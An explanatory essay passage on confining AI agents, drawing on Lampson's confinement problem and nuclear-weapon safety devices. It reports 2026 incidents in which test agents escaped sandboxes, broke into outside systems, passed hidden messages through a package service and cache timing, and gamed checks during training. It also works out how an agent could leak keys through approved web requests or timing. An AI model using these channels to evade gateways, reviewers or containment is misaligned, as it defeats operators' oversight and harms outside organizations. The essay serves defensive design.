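A small barrier is therefore useful even without a complete proof, because people and several different AI models can repeatedly examine its few thousand lines. A kernel with tens of millions of lines is too large to examine as thoroughly, and developers add new code faster than anyone could verify it.

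## What an intact barrier still lets through

Every barrier described so far has deliberate openings. An agent that could send nothing out would do neither harm nor work. Even if every proof held and every chip behaved as documented, an operator would still have to decide what may pass through these openings, and the proofs help very little with that decision.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could safely give private data to a program that someone else wrote. The program, which he calls a service, can do its job badly, but then the customer has the wrong results as evidence. It can also pass the data to the program's owner, which generally leaves no sign.

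Lampson assumes that the system already blocks all unauthorized access, and then lists ways to leak data anyway. The service can write a file that its owner opens later. It can lock and unlock a file in a pattern that another program observes, or vary how hard it works the computer so that another program notices the change in speed. It can even hide data in its bill, which the owner has to receive. He sorts these into three kinds:

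- **Storage channels** are places that the service can write and another program can read.
- **Legitimate channels**, such as the bill, exist to carry information out.
- **Covert channels**, such as the load on the machine, were never intended to carry information.

seL4's confidentiality proof deals with storage channels, and the unfinished work on time protection deals with covert ones. Neither restricts what a program sends through a legitimate channel. Nor does a correct kernel remove covert channels automatically. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes them as typically a side effect of a trusted computing base that is working properly.

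The simplest rule Lampson considers is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He dismisses it as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His next rule lets the program call others if each is either trusted or also confined.

This second rule has consequences for AI agents that Lampson did not need to consider. His customer could safely receive the service's answer, because the service only had to be prevented from passing the customer's data to anyone else. But an agent's answer may be a program that the customer then runs. The program gets the rights of the machine it runs on, so either that machine needs a barrier too or someone has to check the code first.

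According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson concluded that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow the systems down unreasonably. The claim about legitimate channels was plausible for a bill, which is short and has a known format. An agent's useful output is long and varied, so today the legitimate channel is probably the hardest to narrow without making the agent useless.

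### How much a channel can carry

Suppose an agent can choose b bits freely in each message and sends n messages. Each message has 2ᵇ possible forms, so there are (2ᵇ)ⁿ = 2ᵇⁿ possible sequences. Someone who reads them all can learn at most

b × n bits.

Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could leak a few bits or tens of bits. The table compares several kinds of agent output for a 256-bit secret key and the 1,050 GB of weights from the earlier example. It assumes each free character in a web address can be one of 64 symbols and so carries 6 bits.

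| What the agent may send | Bits per message | Messages needed to leak the key | Messages needed to leak the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or a no | 1 | 256 | 8.4 trillion |
| A request for one of 1,024 approved web pages | 10 | 26 | 840 billion |
| A web address with 100 free characters | 600 | 1 | 14 billion |
| 100 kilobytes of code | 800,000 | 1 | 10.5 million |

The second row shows the limits of a list of approved addresses. If the agent and an accomplice agree in advance which page stands for which ten bits, the agent can send the key in 26 ordinary-looking requests. The accomplice must be able to see the requests, for instance by running one of the websites or reading its logs. This kind of signaling is realistic, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were supposed to work separately during training had used web addresses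 to store messages for one another.

The formula counts only the contents of the messages. If the agent can choose among k moments to send each message, each can carry up to an extra log₂ k bits. If the agent can withhold a yes-or-no answer, there are three possible outcomes instead of two, so each answer can carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits and the key leaks in 162 answers instead of 256. An operator can prevent this by releasing answers at fixed times and treating a missing answer as a no.

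As with timing channels, low capacity protects a model's weights far better than it protects a key. An agent that sent 1,000 web addresses a day, each with 100 free characters, would need about 38,000 years to leak the weights. Keys therefore belong in the gateway, out of the agent's reach.

But the number of bits in a message does not determine how much harm it can do. If a company asks an agent whether a software update is safe to install, a false yes takes only one bit. This is the other harm on Lampson's list, a service that does not do what it promised. He saw no general technical solution to it short of certifying the program, which nobody can yet do for a large AI model.

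### Which layer failed in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes failures in two layers. The agents gained control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox, and they misused a service OpenAI had provided for installing software packages.

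A verified hypervisor or kernel might have protected the first layer, but it probably would not have prevented the incident. Other agents had already reached the internet through the package service in May, apparently without first leaving their sandbox. A verified kernel would have passed their requests to the service, as its policy required.

The agents also used the service to leave each other messages. In May they did this with the access OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a flaw, so a service with no flaws would still have carried the messages. Lampson described this kind of storage channel, in which one program writes a file and another reads it later.

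A verified barrier might have helped more around the package service than around the agents. If the service could have reached only a few approved package sites, through a small gateway like the one in the seL4 example, taking it over would not have given access to the whole internet. Giving each agent a separate read-only copy of the packages would also have removed the message board, although someone would have had to predict which packages the agents needed.

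Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left a connection open.

In this case the failure was in the configuration, which a verified kernel would have enforced exactly as written. Verified systems do have one advantage here, because the full description of an seL4 system would list the network connection, and a simple program could compare that description with a written requirement that the tests have none. Someone would still have to write that requirement and apply it to the partner's machines.

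Anthropic found the incidents in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. If each run met the strictest nuclear standard for accidents, the one-in-a-million chance Walske set for a weapon in an accident, 141,006 runs would still have a 13 percent chance of producing at least one incident. By comparison, American nuclear weapons had only 32 accidents in three decades.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. The agent was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

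The first assumption was false. Monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. In a weapon, the heat of a fire disables a weak link directly, without human review.

The gap was in the network around the sandbox, so a verified kernel beneath the sandbox would not have closed it. Trying to prove that no route to the internet existed would have revealed the gap, but only if the proof had to cover the network equipment as well as the computer. OpenAI says it has since added blocking controls at two independent layers.

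The best evidence for verified isolation comes from OpenAI's tests of its own barriers. OpenAI's October 2026 post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes how its strongest models attacked those barriers at the company's direction. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines. They also communicated between tasks that should have been isolated, using the timing of a processor's cache, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Verified hypervisors address the escapes, and seL4's time protection is an attempt to prevent communication through cache timing.

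A verified kernel is therefore more relevant to these test results than to any of the three incidents. An operator needs to control both the code and the traffic. In tests by Red Hat, a virtual machine stopped a kernel attack but let secret data leave as ordinary network traffic, while a network filter blocked the traffic but not the kernel attack.

### Testing the strong-link comparison

A strong link could guard a permitted channel if harmful requests looked different from useful ones. Bayes' rule shows how different they would have to look. Someone who inspects a request x should update the odds that it is harmful as follows:

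odds after seeing x = odds before × P(x | harmful) / P(x | useful).

For a strong link, a signal is "harmful" if an accident produced it. A deliberate command almost always produces the right pattern, so the ratio is roughly the chance that an accident produces it, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ if the accident generates the pattern by fair coin flips. The right pattern is therefore very strong evidence that the signal was deliberate. If an agent's harmful requests have exactly the same form as its useful ones, the ratio is 1, and inspecting a request doesn't help distinguish the two.

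In the Anthropic tests, the models had to break into practice systems, so trying a weak password on a login page was part of the exercise, but the same action against a real company was an intrusion. Anthropic concludes that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on how the model understands its situation, which a gateway cannot determine from the request.

A gateway can read the destination, though, and sometimes this is enough. A list of the practice systems' addresses would have separated nearly all of the permitted attacks from the others. But such a list would have made tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, less realistic. According to OpenAI, the institute deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then took two unsanctioned actions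 of a kind that a strict list of addresses could have prevented.

Checking a request's destination does not separate useful requests from harmful ones when both go to the same place. For example, when a software company has its agent submit code changes, a change with a hidden flaw arrives by the same route and in the same format as a good one. A reviewer has to understand the code to tell them apart.

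Agents can also learn what a check accepts, because training adjusts a model toward whatever earns a reward. A fire does not adapt to a strong link in this way. OpenAI found cases in which agents got answers by unintended routes during training, were rewarded, and became more likely to do it again. If a gateway's approval helps an agent finish its task, training can make harmful requests look more like acceptable ones, even if no one intends it.

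### Fixed formats and signing keys

The gateway could accept only messages in a fixed format. Suppose an agent books meetings by choosing one of 20 rooms and one of 40 time slots. There are 800 possible bookings, so each carries at most log₂ 800 ≈ 9.6 bits. The program that reads them handles only two small numbers, so a malformed message has few ways to exploit a bug. The agent could still book every room using valid messages. The method also does not suit an agent that writes software, because nobody can list all the useful programs in advance.

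Lampson proposed a stricter rule called masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. He compared it to a purchase order, where the customer works out the bill from published prices and the service can only accept or refuse the job.

To apply masking to an agent's web access, an operator could fetch the same 30 pages at the same times every day, regardless of what the agent requested. Those fetches would carry no information from the agent, but the agent could not follow a new link until a person added it to the list. Lampson also offers a less demanding alternative for covert channels, which is to accept some leakage and limit their capacity.

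A signing key held by a person is a closer counterpart to the unique signal. An operator could require a digital signature for certain actions, such as paying an invoice:

1. The agent writes the request.
2. A separate device shows the exact request to a person.
3. If the person approves, the device adds a serial number and signs both with a key that never leaves it.
4. The gateway checks the signature and serial number, and carries out that request once.

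Common signature schemes make forgery about as hard as guessing a 128-bit number, a chance of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ per guess. This resists guessing far better than a strong link does. An agent also can't reuse an old signature, because each one is valid for only one request. The gateway holds only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

The weak point is the person who approves requests, because a signature doesn't prove that they understood what they signed. Careful approval is also slow. If an agent makes 500 tool calls and a person spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes more than four hours. Most operators would therefore require signatures only for risky actions, and would then have to decide which actions are risky.

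Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves 5 percent of harmful requests. If the agent makes 20 different attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. An operator could copy the strong link's lock by stopping the agent after the first refusal. A harmful request would then get through only if the reviewer approved the first one, so the chance would fall to 5 percent. But every mistaken refusal would also stop useful work until somebody investigated.

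Another AI model can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI offers a mode in which a second model, much faster than a person, checks tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the Hugging Face incident. But the agents in those runs had no reviewer to get past, and it might flag fewer dangerous actions by agents that had learned to write requests it would approve.

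### One-way links and offline copies

A one-way link is hardware that passes data in only one direction, such as an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If all of an agent's connections carried data only inward, the agent could read but could not send anything over the network, even if the software had flaws. People would have to carry its results out by some other route, and each result would again be a permitted message.

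OpenAI has adopted a looser version of this idea. It restarted training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026 and now trains them without live internet access. Engadget describes an "offline world" of indexed and stored web pages that agents can use instead. OpenAI says training and most evaluation do not need live access.

Complete separation would be burdensome. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who said that training depends on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centers off from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefits would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

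Partial separation leaves gaps. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI cut back its connections after the July incident but kept some for measurements, logs and authentication. The agents it assigned to attack the environment found flaws in almost all of these services. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened the network restrictions.

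Isolation suits training better than ordinary use, because a training run mainly has to produce scores, logs and new weights, and its actions don't need to affect anyone outside. A customer who asks an agent to answer email or order supplies needs it to send messages to real people, which it can't do if it only has access to a stored copy of the web.

### Accident or adversary

Nuclear weapons have one set of devices to guard against accidents and another to guard against unauthorized use. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes safety, security and use control as three separate disciplines. Exclusion regions and strong links belong to safety. Use control includes the permissive action link, or PAL, a switch that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code.

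PALs date from the early 1960s. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists versions with codes of 4, 6 and 12 digits. Two different codes have to be entered close together, so no single person can arm a weapon. Most versions also lock after a limited number of wrong attempts.

The limit on attempts is essential because someone who could try one four-digit code per second would exhaust all 10,000 in under three hours. If the switch locked after ten attempts, the chance of success would be 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100 billion with a 12-digit code. The code also has to stay secret, whereas the unique signal can be public because it protects against accidents such as fires.

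There is a good argument for treating a capable agent as an accident risk. Anthropic saw no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own; they were doing the assigned task, mostly under the false belief that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. The newest of the three models stopped when it realized its target was real, although Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. OpenAI likewise describes the July attack as a byproduct of models trying to solve test problems. On this view, operators should remove accidental connections, set solvable tasks and state clearly what is off limits.

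OpenAI's measurements give this view some support. In later tests, running its agents with the instructions and software that customers use could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. If the barrier stays the same, a hundredfold drop in attempts reduces breaches as much as making the barrier a hundred times harder to break. But this helps only in runs that use those safeguards, and companies often turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do.

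The argument for treating an agent as an adversary, rather than as a passive hazard such as fire, is that it searches harder for another route when one is blocked. OpenAI closed one route on 5 and 6 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Agents that could not make progress on their task looked for other ways to finish it and shared what they found. The test included 198 problems, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on their message board.

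A second barrier also adds much less protection against an agent that keeps its progress than against an accident. If two barriers each fail independently one time in 1,000, an accident such as a fire gets past both only about one time in a million, because it has to defeat them at once. An agent that keeps its progress needs on average about 1,000 attempts to get past the first barrier and another 1,000 for the second, or 2,000 in total. To recover most of the protection, the operator has to detect the first failure and restore that barrier before the agent can work on the second.

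A barrier around a capable agent should meet the standard for an adversary, even if the agent has no wish to escape, because a flaw gives the same access to an agent that misunderstands its task as to one that means harm. It is still worth reducing the number of attempts to get past the barrier. This is easier with an agent than with a human spy because the company chooses the agent's training, instructions and tasks.

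This makes the PAL a better model than the unique signal for actions that could do serious damage. The operator would need secret keys that only people hold, a second approver for the most dangerous actions, and a lock that engages after a few refusals. The keys have to stay out of the agent's reach. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents used working credentials that people had left exposed on the public internet.
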